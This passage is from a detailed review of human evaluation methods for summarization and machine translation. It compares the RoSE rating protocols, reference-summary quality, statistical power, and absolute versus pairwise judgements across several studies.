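The models rank, from best to worst, GPT-3, BART, BRIO, T0 under Prior and Ref-free, and BRIO, BART, T0, GPT-3 under Ref-based and ACU. A developer choosing among these four models would pick GPT-3 based on a Ref-free study but reject it first based on an ACU study, even though both studies used the same summaries and the same pool of annotators.

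Kendall's tau is 1 for Prior and Ref-free, and also 1 for Ref-based and ACU, because within each camp the orders are identical. Between Ref-free and ACU, the six pairs of systems compare as follows:

| Pair | Ahead under Ref-free | Ahead under ACU | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and BART | GPT-3 | BART | No |
| GPT-3 and BRIO | GPT-3 | BRIO | No |
| GPT-3 and T0 | GPT-3 | T0 | No |
| BART and BRIO | BART | BRIO | No |
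| BART and T0 | BART | BART | Yes |
| BRIO and T0 | BRIO | BRIO | Yes |

Two pairs agree and four are reversed, so tau is (2 − 4) / 6, or −0.33. Taken alone, this is weak evidence. Four systems can be ordered in 24 ways, and 9 of those orders give a tau of −0.33 or lower against the ACU ranking. A random order would match the ACU ranking exactly 1 time in 24, so even perfect agreement would not be very rare by chance.

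The gaps between systems' average ratings are more informative than tau. Liu and colleagues report these averages without confidence intervals, so estimating the uncertainty requires an assumption. If the gap between two systems' ratings varied across articles with a standard deviation of one point, the average gap over 100 articles would have a standard error of 0.1 and a 95% interval of about ±0.2.

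By that standard, BART's 0.03 lead over BRIO under Ref-free is not meaningful. GPT-3's last place is also uncertain, because GPT-3 trails T0 by 0.10 under Ref-based and by less than three percentage points under ACU. If the systems within each pair swapped places, tau would rise from −0.33 to 0.33.

The reversal between GPT-3 and BRIO is much more robust. GPT-3 leads by 0.27 under Ref-free, while BRIO leads by 0.33 under Ref-based and by 16 percentage points under ACU. GPT-3 also leads BART by 0.24 under Ref-free but trails it by 0.19 under Ref-based and by 10 percentage points under ACU. GPT-3 ranks first under two protocols and last under the other two, but the better-supported finding is that it beat two fine-tuned systems when annotators had the article and lost to both when they had the reference.

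Length can't explain this split, though it might explain the one over the twelve systems. GPT-3 and BART both averaged 69.5 words, yet annotators who saw the article preferred GPT-3 and those who saw the reference preferred BART. Something else about the summaries must be responsible, such as their style or their choice of facts. The table has raw ACU scores, but penalizing length doesn't change the order of the systems. Applying the CNN/DailyMail length penalty to each system's average length gives roughly 0.39 for BRIO, 0.32 for BART, 0.28 for T0 and 0.23 for GPT-3.

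Liu and colleagues also mixed the references into the Prior and Ref-free tasks as if they were another system's output. The references averaged 2.85 under Prior and 2.94 under Ref-free, below all four models. So under Ref-based and ACU, a system scores higher for resembling texts that the same pool of annotators rated lowest.

*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) describes a 2022 study in which Goyal, Li and Durrett found that people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of fine-tuned models, but automatic metrics gave GPT-3's summaries much lower scores. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the metrics could not reliably evaluate such summaries. RoSE complicates that conclusion, because human annotators also ranked GPT-3 last when they had to compare its summaries with a reference, as many of the metrics do. At least part of the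 disagreement between people and metrics therefore came from the difference between choosing a preferred summary and judging how well a summary matches a reference.

These models date from 2022 or earlier, and OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that text-davinci-002 would no longer be available from January 4, 2024. The scores therefore don't show which kind of model summarizes news best today. They are still useful as evidence about protocols, and the models' age hardly matters for that purpose, provided that their outputs differ in ways that newer outputs might too.

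### What 100 articles can settle

Liu and colleagues estimated statistical power by simulation on the existing ACU scores. For each pair of systems, they drew many bootstrap samples of articles and counted how often the difference between the two systems was statistically significant. For close pairs, power was about 0.20 with 100 articles and 0.50 with 500, so about four in five studies with 100 articles would miss the difference, as would about half of those with 500.

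Some of the twelve systems have very close scores. On all 500 articles, GLOBAL, GOLD and FROST had normalized ACU scores of 34.1, 33.8 and 33.7 out of 100, so their order in any sample of 100 articles is largely due to chance.

The researchers knew this when they chose 100 articles for the protocol comparison. They explain that they wanted to see trends among protocols, not to establish significant differences among systems, and that 100 examples were enough for that. This is a reasonable defence for the correlations, because the width of the intervals in the correlation table depends on the number of systems, not the number of articles. Annotating thirty systems on 100 articles would have helped far more than annotating twelve on 500. With thirty systems, an observed correlation of −0.247 would have an interval of about −0.56 to 0.12, compared with −0.72 to 0.38 with twelve.

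The defence works less well for GPT-3. Saying that a particular model rises or falls under a protocol is a claim about differences among systems, which the researchers had decided not to test. The large gaps between GPT-3 and BRIO would probably hold up if tested, and anyone can check, since Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) have released both sets of ratings and code for computing confidence intervals. Other researchers already reuse the ratings. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024), for example, tests an automatic metric against RoSE's reference-free and reference-based scores for the twelve systems. Any uncertainty in those scores also affects such tests.

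The comparison also covers only one kind of text, because annotators used the three rating protocols on CNN/DailyMail but not on XSum or SamSum. Dai and colleagues point out that most of the widely used collections of human judgements about summaries come from news, and that results don't always transfer. In one study they cite, metrics for factual accuracy correlated with human judgements at 0.45 to 0.59 on news but essentially not at all on biomedical texts. The two camps might also be closer together on one-sentence summaries, where systems have less room to differ in length.

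Liu and colleagues ran the power simulation separately for each of the four protocols. ACU had more power than Ref-based, as expected from its higher agreement, but Prior and Ref-free had more power than either. These results seem to imply that a researcher who wants significant results from a small budget should not show annotators a reference, and perhaps not even the article.

Liu and colleagues warn against comparing the figures this way because the protocols measure different things. Statistical power depends on how large and consistent a difference is, whatever the difference consists of. If annotators reliably give higher marks to longer summaries, a small study will easily separate a system that writes 70 words from one that writes 55, even if the extra 15 words are padding.

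## Whether a reference text is a fair standard

GPT-3's last place under RoSE's two reference-based protocols counts against it only if the references were good summaries, and RoSE's annotators had rated the references below the summaries from all four models. A preference for longer summaries may explain part of that low rating, since the references averaged 55 words and the shortest model summaries averaged 62. But if the references are poor, the reference-based protocols are the ones that ranked the models incorrectly.

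### Where the references come from

The references in the usual news datasets come from news websites and were not written to serve as a standard. As Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) explain in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet-point highlights that came with the articles on the two sites, and XSum uses the bold opening of BBC articles.

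One DailyMail article is about a pink Hermès handbag on sale for £140,000. Its reference summary leaves out the price and the colour. It describes a rare tote that shops don't stock, says experts think it's a good investment, and ends with two celebrity fans of Hermès, a brand it hasn't mentioned until then. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which Zhang and colleagues call Instruct Davinci, gave the price, mentioned the rubies on the bag and described it as a collector's item and an investment. Annotators checking that summary for the reference's facts would find little beyond the point about investment.

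Zhang and colleagues had crowd workers rate summaries of 100 articles from each dataset. In the table, faithfulness is the share of judgements that a summary was true to its article, and the other two qualities are rated out of 5.

| Dataset | Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | References | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BRIO | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.40 |
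| CNN/DailyMail | Instruct Davinci | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| XSum | References | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| XSum | BRIO | 0.58 | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| XSum | Instruct Davinci | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |

The 0.37 for XSum's references is probably partly due to how the dataset was built. Each reference is the opening sentence of an article, which was removed from the article itself, so a name or number that appears only in that sentence looks invented to anyone who checks it against the remaining text.

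### Models that imitate their references

Fine-tuned summarizers learn from hundreds of thousands of these references, and they pick up the references' style as well as the general task of summarizing. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared BRIO, T0 and the same version of GPT-3 that RoSE used on 100 new articles each from CNN and the BBC. BRIO was trained on CNN/DailyMail for the CNN articles and on XSum for the BBC articles. On CNN articles, 36% of the two-word sequences in BRIO's summaries didn't occur in the article, compared with 61% on BBC articles. The references differ in the same direction, with 54% in the CNN part of CNN/DailyMail and 82% in XSum. GPT-3's figure was almost the same for both sources, at 41% for CNN and 42% for the BBC.

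BRIO was also trained on articles with their first sentence removed. When given complete BBC articles, it produced very poor summaries about 30% of the time, including one that was only a picture credit. Goyal and colleagues replaced these summaries by hand before showing any to annotators.

Scoring summaries by how closely they match a reference favors models trained on references from the same dataset. Goyal and colleagues computed ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary and a reference share in the same order, for 500 articles from each of four sources. T0 had trained on the datasets behind three of them, and it beat GPT-3 by about 4 points on CNN, 6 on DailyMail and 15 on XSum. On Newsroom, which T0 had not trained on, GPT-3 led by about 1 point. In RoSE, however, T0 beat GPT-3 only narrowly on content units, so training on a dataset's references among many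 other tasks doesn't guarantee a large advantage.

Poor references can also make a model worse. When Zhang and colleagues put five XSum articles with their references into Instruct Davinci's prompt as examples, its faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77. Better references seem to help. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023), a later paper by several of RoSE's researchers, small models trained on improved references matched or beat large ones when language models were the judges.

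Goyal and colleagues then asked three annotators per article to pick the best and the worst of the three summaries and explain their choices. The researchers didn't define quality. They told annotators to choose what they would like to see while browsing the web, but also to check the facts. The table gives the share of articles on which a majority picked each system, with ties allowed.

| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
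|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

GPT-3's lead over the runner-up was statistically significant on both sets, although the three annotators chose it unanimously on fewer than 30% of the articles. Its summaries were also longer, at roughly 68 words to BRIO's 58 on CNN. The summary people would most like to read isn't necessarily the one with the most important content, so this study can't settle whether reference matching misjudged the salience of what GPT-3 included. It does show that readers wanted something other than similarity to the references.

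### What better references changed

To get better references, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers, who had passed a trial round, to summarize 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. Three writers summarized each article, for $4 a summary. Crowd workers judged 93% of a sample of the new summaries faithful, compared with 64% of the old references, and rated their relevance 4.26, compared with 3.45. Instruct Davinci's summaries scored higher than both, at 98% for faithfulness and 4.40 for relevance.

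Six annotators then compared the writers' summaries directly with Instruct Davinci's, judging the same 100 pairs. The two sides' summaries were almost equal in average length. Overall, the annotators preferred each side equally often, and when asked which summary contained more facts, they chose the writer's 51.1% of the time. But agreement on overall preference was close to chance, with an alpha of 0.07, and some annotators consistently leaned towards the model and others towards the writers. One annotator, who had also been a writer, rephrased heavily when summarizing but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though they copied much longer stretches of the article.

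The new references improved at least one automatic metric. With XSum's own references, systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful (tau was −0.27). When the researchers recomputed ROUGE-L with the freelancers' summaries, the correlation became clearly positive. They did not have people match systems' outputs against the new references in a protocol like RoSE's, which would have been the most direct test of whether bad references caused GPT-3's last place. We therefore don't know from this study whether GPT-3 would have ranked higher.

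If well-paid writers only tie with a model, it is odd to treat a writer's summary as the truth and mark the model down wherever it differs. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection against RoSE's method in particular, and it applies even when the references are good. The choice of writer also matters. *References Matter* (2025) found that summaries of the same text by different people vary far more than summaries by different language models. In *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short summaries of scientific papers, human-written summaries had the lowest overlap with the papers' abstracts, but this result changed when other researchers' summaries served as references. Using several weighted references, as in the Pyramid method, would at least keep one person's choices from deciding the score.

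Evaluators can also draw the checklist from the source instead of a reference. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,800 conversations in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*. Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts in each conversation and then reviewed its own list. Facts that passed the review went straight into the benchmark. Four of the researchers judged only the rejected facts and restored 1,659 of them. The final list has 27,631 facts, so no person judged the importance of about 94% of them. This method avoids the quirks of a website's highlights, but the checklist then depends mostly on which facts a language model selects as important.

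### One version of the task

RoSE's researchers, Liu and colleagues, concede that people often dislike the references, and conclude that a dataset such as CNN/DailyMail should be used only for suitable purposes. They consider "summarize this article" too vague a task to evaluate. In their view, a reference and requirements such as a maximum length define one version of the task, so annotators can measure how well a system performs it. Goyal and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, similarly accept that a developer with a large set of good summaries to emulate might do better with a fine-tuned model than with GPT-3.

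This defence justifies the protocol well but does little to show that the ranking holds generally. A website that wants highlights in the DailyMail's style has reason to prefer BRIO. BRIO's first place is much less informative for someone who wants an article's important points, because the DailyMail's editors may have had other aims.

The reply is stronger for automatic metrics. ROUGE compares a summary with a reference, so if its scores differ from the judgements of people who never saw the reference, the problem may be the reference rather than how ROUGE compares texts. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend testing reference-based metrics against reference-based judgements. The table gives system-level tau for five such metrics over RoSE's twelve fine-tuned systems. METEOR and BERTScore measure similarity of wording and meaning, QAEval measures whether a summary answers questions drawn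 from the reference, and Lite³Pyramid automates the checking of content units.

| Metric | Prior | Ref-free | Ref-based | Normalized ACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.061 | −0.212 | 0.840 | 0.636 |
| BERTScore | −0.091 | −0.182 | 0.779 | 0.485 |
| METEOR | 0.394 | 0.242 | 0.382 | 0.485 |
| QAEval | 0.485 | 0.515 | −0.076 | 0.151 |
| Lite³Pyramid | 0.576 | 0.667 | −0.168 | 0.121 |

Twelve systems make 66 pairs. ROUGE-1 reverses the Ref-based order of about 5 pairs and the Ref-free order of about 40. With so few systems, the 40 could easily be due to chance. Even so, a researcher validating metrics would choose ROUGE-1 using Ref-based ratings and Lite³Pyramid using Ref-free ratings.

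The last two rows don't fully fit the recommendation. QAEval and Lite³Pyramid both use the reference, yet they agree with annotators who didn't see it and hardly at all with those who did. Length is the likely reason. Both metrics reward a summary for covering the reference and don't penalize it for including other content. The raw ACU score has no length penalty either, and both metrics have a tau of 0.849 with it on all 500 articles. The standard form of ROUGE-1, which penalizes extra words, has a tau of only 0.151 with the raw score, while a version that measures only coverage has 0.788. Sharing a reference is therefore not enough for a metric to agree with a human protocol, because the two also have to treat length the same way.

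The correlation also depends on which systems are compared. Zhang and colleagues found a tau of 0.72 between ROUGE-L and relevance ratings on CNN/DailyMail, while RoSE reports −0.212 between ROUGE-L and Ref-free ratings on the same dataset. But Zhang and colleagues' systems ranged from a GPT-3 model that scored 1.84 out of 5 to one that scored 4.60, a gap wide enough to show up in almost any metric. Even so, ROUGE-L gave higher scores to fine-tuned models than to instructed ones that people had rated higher.

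References can influence a metric even when it doesn't use them for scoring. Goyal and colleagues tested metrics that compare a summary only with its article, and none matched people's ranking of the three systems on both kinds of news. Some of these metrics had been trained with the datasets' references as examples of factual summaries.

### Human summaries ahead again

In 2023, language models seemed to have permanently surpassed poor reference texts. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) asked two graduate students per task to compare human and model summaries of 50 texts in each of five tasks, including news, dialogue and computer code. The students preferred the models' summaries in every task.

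Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (June 2026) answered with *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, which compared human references with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The five datasets cover Chinese web novels, scientific papers rewritten for the public, sets of news articles about one event, recorded conference talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 sources, three crowd workers saw the source and six unlabelled summaries. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality.

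The human summaries won 66% to 90% of their pairings with the models' summaries. They led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, but trailed GPT-5.4 and Claude by 0.13 to 0.25 on coherence. A preference for longer summaries can't easily explain the result, because the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources.

These references have more reputable origins than website highlights. They include synopses by human editors, abstracts of scientific papers and the EU's official summaries of its laws. But they may also contain information that isn't in the source text. When automatic fact-checkers used only the source text, the human summaries of scientific papers scored 0.052 below the models' average. Their scores recovered once the checkers could also search the web, which suggests that the writers had added true background information. Crowd workers rating faithfulness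 could consult outside sources for general knowledge, so this protocol didn't penalize such additions as a strict comparison with the source text would have.

The models might have seen the published references in training, so the researchers also commissioned new ones. Eighty-one crowd workers wrote 120 summaries, 24 for each of the five datasets, without using AI. They followed the same detailed instructions as the models. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. The average lead rose from 0.38 to 0.44 on informativeness and from 0.34 to 0.39 on faithfulness.

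Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the models' exposure to the old references had hidden part of the human advantage. But the new writers also had instructions that the old ones had never seen, which could also explain the larger advantage. The increases are small given that there are only 24 texts per dataset, and they mainly show that the human lead doesn't depend on one set of references. It is less clear how thoroughly everyone read the sources. According to the instructions, a novel may exceed 100,000 characters. To finish one in two hours, a worker would have to read more than 800 characters a minute and would have no time left to write.

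The annotators agreed unusually well, with alphas from 0.70 to 0.84, compared with 0.22 for RoSE's Ref-free annotators. Selection partly explains this. One expert per dataset scored 20 examples, and only the 167 of 787 candidates whose ratings correlated well with the expert's could take part. The researchers later excluded anyone whose ratings drifted too far from the other annotators'. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, whose expert annotators had an average agreement of just 0.044, warns that constraining a protocol can produce "artificial" agreement that hides differences in what people prefer. The ranking in the 2026 study may therefore partly reflect the tastes of five experts.

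### Whether fluency hid missing content

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also argue that the earlier results favoured the models because annotators gave only an overall judgement, so smooth writing could make up for missing information. Rating each quality separately exposes the missing information.

Their own data don't test this. Their annotators also gave overall judgements, which favoured the human summaries by a wide margin. Perhaps rating informativeness and faithfulness first made annotators give content more weight in the ranking. Or the human summaries may have been better on balance, since even their smallest leads on those two qualities add up to 0.34 points, more than their largest deficit on coherence. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to give the same summaries to two randomly chosen groups, one that only ranks them and one that rates the separate qualities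 first.

The earlier studies also fit the explanation badly, because some of them measured the qualities separately. Zhang and colleagues' annotators rated the old references below Instruct Davinci on faithfulness and relevance as well as coherence, and on XSum the gap in relevance (1.28 points) was far larger than the gap in coherence (0.28). Pu and colleagues had annotators count sentences containing unsupported or contradictory claims, and they found 62 in the human summaries of multiple news articles and 5 in GPT-4's. Some of the 62 may have been true background that the articles left out, since most of the errors in the human summaries added to the source rather than contradicting it. Even so, fluency can't have hidden missing content from annotators who were asked about content directly.

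Differences between the references explain these results more simply. The 2023 studies mostly compared models with text that websites had published for other purposes, and the models won. Instruct Davinci only tied with the freelancers' purpose-written summaries. The 2026 references, which came largely from editors, scientists and officials, beat much stronger models. But the annotators, kinds of text and source lengths also changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the reversal is due to the references.

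## Rating outputs singly and comparing them side by side

Protocols also differ in how annotators answer. In an absolute rating, an annotator reads one output and gives it a score, such as 5 out of 7. In a pairwise choice, the annotator reads two outputs for the same input and picks the better one, usually with the option of a tie. In a hybrid of the two, several outputs appear together but each gets its own score. Liu and colleagues used the hybrid for RoSE's three rating protocols. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also used it, and annotators were told that the second response was there only to help them use the 1–5 scale consistently.

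### Why the answers could differ

Absolute ratings work best when annotators agree on what each score means, and often they don't. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators gave average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. If each had rated a different system, the most lenient annotator's system would probably have won regardless of its quality. When every annotator rates every system, leniency raises all the averages equally and doesn't change the ranking. But these three also disagreed about how the systems compared, and correcting for leniency can't remove that disagreement.

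Annotators who compare two outputs don't need a shared rating scale, and seeing the second output may help them notice what is wrong with the first. Someone who reads only Summary 1 of the bridge article may never think about the detour, but the omission is obvious next to Summary 2.

A side-by-side choice doesn't show whether both outputs are excellent or both are terrible. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, with ten systems making 45. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, therefore suggest using ratings for a rough sorting and then comparisons to order the leading candidates. Their plan assumes that comparisons separate close candidates better than ratings do, which isn't always true. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) found that single ratings did well for similar chatbot models that differed only slightly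 in quality, such as larger and smaller versions of the same model.

In the cleanest test of consistency, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts both rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and choose between pairs of them. The experts' rankings agreed more when they were based on choices (0.795) than on ratings (0.697), on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The advantage remained when both formats had the same number of judgements, and it tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

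However, a comparison may also draw attention to differences that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this on AI judges. They had another model rewrite the answer a judge had liked less, keeping the content the same but making it sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. The rewriting flipped about 35% of the judges' pairwise choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by their absolute scores. The experiment had no human judges, so people may react differently.

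### What the 58% disagreement consists of

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, warned early on that the format could matter a great deal. They used 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Thirteen crowd workers rated the answers singly from 1 to 7, and thirteen others picked the better answer in each pair or called a tie. Both groups had the same guidelines, which mentioned accuracy, coherence and harmlessness but left room for personal judgement. The researchers combined three workers' judgements per item, counted the higher-rated answer in each pair as the winner, and checked whether the two formats gave the same result.

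Single ratings and side-by-side comparisons disagreed on most pairs. In the paper's introduction, the disagreement rate is 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which judged many more pairs, but in the detailed results these figures are reversed. The table shows the human results as shares of all pairs.

| | Choice: tie | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
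| Ratings: answer 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: answer 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result on 40.6% of pairs. On another 45.0%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. On 14.2%, the ratings favoured one answer and the side-by-side choices favoured the other. So about three quarters of the reported disagreement involves a tie.

The ratings tied on 41% of pairs, and rounding may have caused some of those ties. When Bansal and colleagues measured how well workers agreed with each other, they rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number, which turns both 4.67 and 5.33 into 5. They may have done the same here.

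People also disagree when they all use the same format. The researchers compared one worker's pairwise choice with the combined choice of three others, counting it as half an agreement when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, the two formats agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% full agreement plus half of the 45.0% where only one format gave a tie). Switching from choices to ratings therefore produced no more visible disagreement than switching to another worker. Both figures are poor, since chance alone would give the two formats about 56% agreement.

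One worker is noisier than a panel of three, so two panels that both made pairwise choices would probably have agreed on more than 62.7% of pairs. This test could therefore slightly understate the effect of format.

When ties in either format are left out, the two formats picked the same winner 66% of the time. For comparison, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people repeat 75 of their own pairwise choices in a later session, and they picked the same side 68% of the time. They were less consistent when they had first called one response slightly better (59%) than when they had called it much better (74%). Bansal and colleagues' workers also seem to have been less consistent on close pairs. The average gap in ratings was 1.28 points where the formats picked opposite winners and 1.58 where they picked the same one.

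The workers' written explanations suggest that format can change what people pay attention to. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules on length and wording. Both answers broke the rules. Two of the three workers who compared them preferred the second, one because it made more sense and the other because the first was boring. The workers who rated the answers singly checked them against the rules, and gave the first 4, 4 and 5 and the second 2, 1 and 2. This is only one example, and it runs opposite to the tendency described in the paper's abstract, since the second answer was longer and denser but won the comparison and lost on ratings.

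Bansal and colleagues also showed annotators two answers together and had them rate each from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with the single ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, although both used the same scale. The researchers conclude that people attend to different qualities when they see both answers. But they didn't collect a second set of single ratings, which might have disagreed with the first nearly as often.

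### Each format favours its own winner

More importantly, the same paper tested how the choice of format affects which model comes out ahead. The researchers trained two reward models, which are programs that predict how much a judge will like an answer. They trained one on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and the other on its pairwise choices. Alpaca-7B then generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and for each instruction, each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People compared the selected answers with those from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, using both formats. The table shows how many percentage points each selection method added to the win rate of an unselected Alpaca answer.

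| Answers selected with | Gain when people made choices | Gain when people gave ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Choice data | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Rating data | 5.3 | 5.0 |

In each format, the selection method trained on the same kind of data had the higher win rate. However, the reversal depends on a 0.7-point lead in the last column. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for a difference between two such win rates could be as wide as ±6 points with 553 instructions, so the 5.9-point lead in the other column is borderline and the 0.7-point lead is indistinguishable from zero. A safer conclusion is that one method's advantage shrank or disappeared when people rated answers instead of choosing between them.

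The pattern also appeared when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, including with a different type of reward model. That is less surprising, because the reward models had learned to predict GPT-3.5-Turbo's own ratings and choices.

### Marking translation errors side by side

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested the format on a more tightly defined task. Professional translators judged news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or said only which of two translations was better and whether it was much better. The same three translators judged each document in all three ways, so differences between translators can't explain differences between formats, though they might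 in Bansal and colleagues' study.

| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Agreement between translators clearly improved only for side-by-side error marking in German, but individual translators became much more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared the same faulty wording, a translator marked the error in both only 27% of the time when seeing them separately, but 68% of the time when seeing them side by side. For German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%. Marking an error in one translation but missing it in the other creates a false difference between them, which is probably why one-at-a-time marking produced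 so few ties.

When the translators compared Chinese-to-English translations side by side, they marked about a quarter fewer errors in total (9,779, down from 13,275) but more major accuracy errors (3,027, up from 2,120). The researchers looked at 50 passages from one system and found that the translators had overlooked many of these accuracy errors when they saw one translation at a time. Comparison apparently shifted the translators' attention from small points of style to mistakes in meaning. For English to German, the counts hardly changed.

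To test whether format affected the order of systems, Song and colleagues chose five pairs of systems per language, all with similar automatic scores. The three methods favoured the same system in nine of the ten pairs. By chance, all three would have agreed on about one pair in four. The exception was a German pair in which both kinds of error marking favoured one system and simple choices favoured the other, by a margin that was not statistically significant.

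Simple choices gave nearly the same order as one-at-a-time error marking and took about 60% less time per translation, while side-by-side error marking took about 20% more. This evidence is limited because ten chosen pairs are less informative than a full ranking, and the one-at-a-time judgements were made a year before the others.

### One to four translations on a screen

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the hybrid directly and reports a full ranking. For each of 97 English passages, professional translators judged ten Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by a human professional. They marked errors and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. The researchers varied only how many translations appeared on screen at once. The table gives the average score for each machine and for the human translator, with the rank in brackets.

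| Translation | One per screen | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 (1) | 85.4 (2) | 83.2 (1) | 82.5 (1) |
| Algharb | 80.1 (2) | 86.2 (1) | 82.6 (2) | 82.4 (2) |
| Command A | 76.5 (3) | 82.2 (3) | 78.1 (5) | 78.2 (5) |
| Claude 4 | 76.1 (4) | 81.2 (joint 4) | 78.9 (4) | 78.4 (4) |
| Human | 75.5 (5) | 81.2 (joint 4) | 81.3 (3) | 81.1 (3) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.5 (6) | 80.7 (6) | 77.1 (6) | 77.5 (6) |
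| Online-B | 72.4 (7) | 78.6 (7) | 76.0 (8) | 75.0 (8) |
| Mistral Medium | 70.9 (8) | 77.7 (8) | 76.1 (7) | 76.3 (7) |
| Yolu | 66.4 (9) | 75.0 (9) | 70.8 (9) | 70.3 (9) |
| Laniqo | 58.0 (10) | 68.7 (10) | 64.5 (10) | 66.0 (10) |

Every translation scored higher when annotators saw it alongside others. The average over all ten was 72.9 with one translation per screen, 79.7 with two and about 77 with three or four. Comparing scores from different set-ups is therefore risky. For example, DeepSeek-V3's score with two per screen is higher than Gemini's with one.

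The ranking of systems barely changed with the number of translations shown per screen. The rankings with one and three per screen disagree on 4 of the 45 pairs of systems. That gives a tau of 0.82, about what Deutsch, Dror and Roth found between two simulated runs of a single protocol. The rankings with three and four per screen are identical.

The human translation rose the most, from fifth place to joint fourth and then to third, while Command A fell from third to fifth. Four machines appear to beat a professional translator when annotators see one translation per screen, but only two do when they see three or four. Zouhar and colleagues don't test whether this change is statistically significant, but it appears in both of the last two columns, where the human translation is more than two points ahead of the next system. Anyone using such a study to decide whether machines have overtaken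 professionals would have to consider the format.

Showing three translations together also cut the average time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, partly because translators could read the source once for all three. The average difference between two translators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. In a smaller trial with other annotators, who saw one translation per screen throughout, clearer guidelines and a better-explained scale reduced this difference by nearly as much, from 15.9 to 13.4.

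In the hybrid, a translation's score may depend on its neighbours. Zouhar and colleagues found that a stronger neighbour lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average. This effect is small compared with most gaps in the table, and random grouping spreads it over all the systems.

### Changing the format and changing the question

RoSE's three rating protocols shared a format but differed in the text annotators read and the question they answered, so its large reversals had a cause other than format. Ratings against the article and ratings against the reference had a system-level correlation of −0.25. In the translation study, where the question stayed the same, scores with one translation per screen and scores with three had a correlation of 0.98. Laniqo and Yolu make this comparison a little unfair, because they are so far behind the rest that almost any sensible format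 would put them last. But among the six translations in the middle of the table, 11 of the 15 pairs still kept their order.

The format matters more for single passages than for the ranking of systems. Song and colleagues measured how often two of their methods gave the same result for a pair of translated passages, counting it as a disagreement when only one method gave a tie. One-at-a-time and side-by-side error marking, which differ only in format, matched on 63.5% of pairs. Side-by-side error marking and side-by-side choice, which differ only in the task, matched on 62.8%. One-at-a-time error marking and side-by-side choice, which differ in both, matched on 55.4%. The order of the systems stayed almost the same, so much of this disagreement must cancel out over many passages.

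Changing the format also doesn't show how annotators would judge a quality they weren't asked about. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts read reports from three AI research tools and award gold, silver and bronze medals according to their own preferences. In a separate task, the experts marked irrelevant passages, rated how fully each report covered the topic, and checked whether its citations supported its claims. The researchers conclude that overall preferences are best suited to comparing whole systems, and that judging a particular quality requires asking about it explicitly. A report that wins the gold medal may still have bad citations, and so may a report with a high overall score out of seven.

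## Error marking, overall scores and annotator expertise in translation

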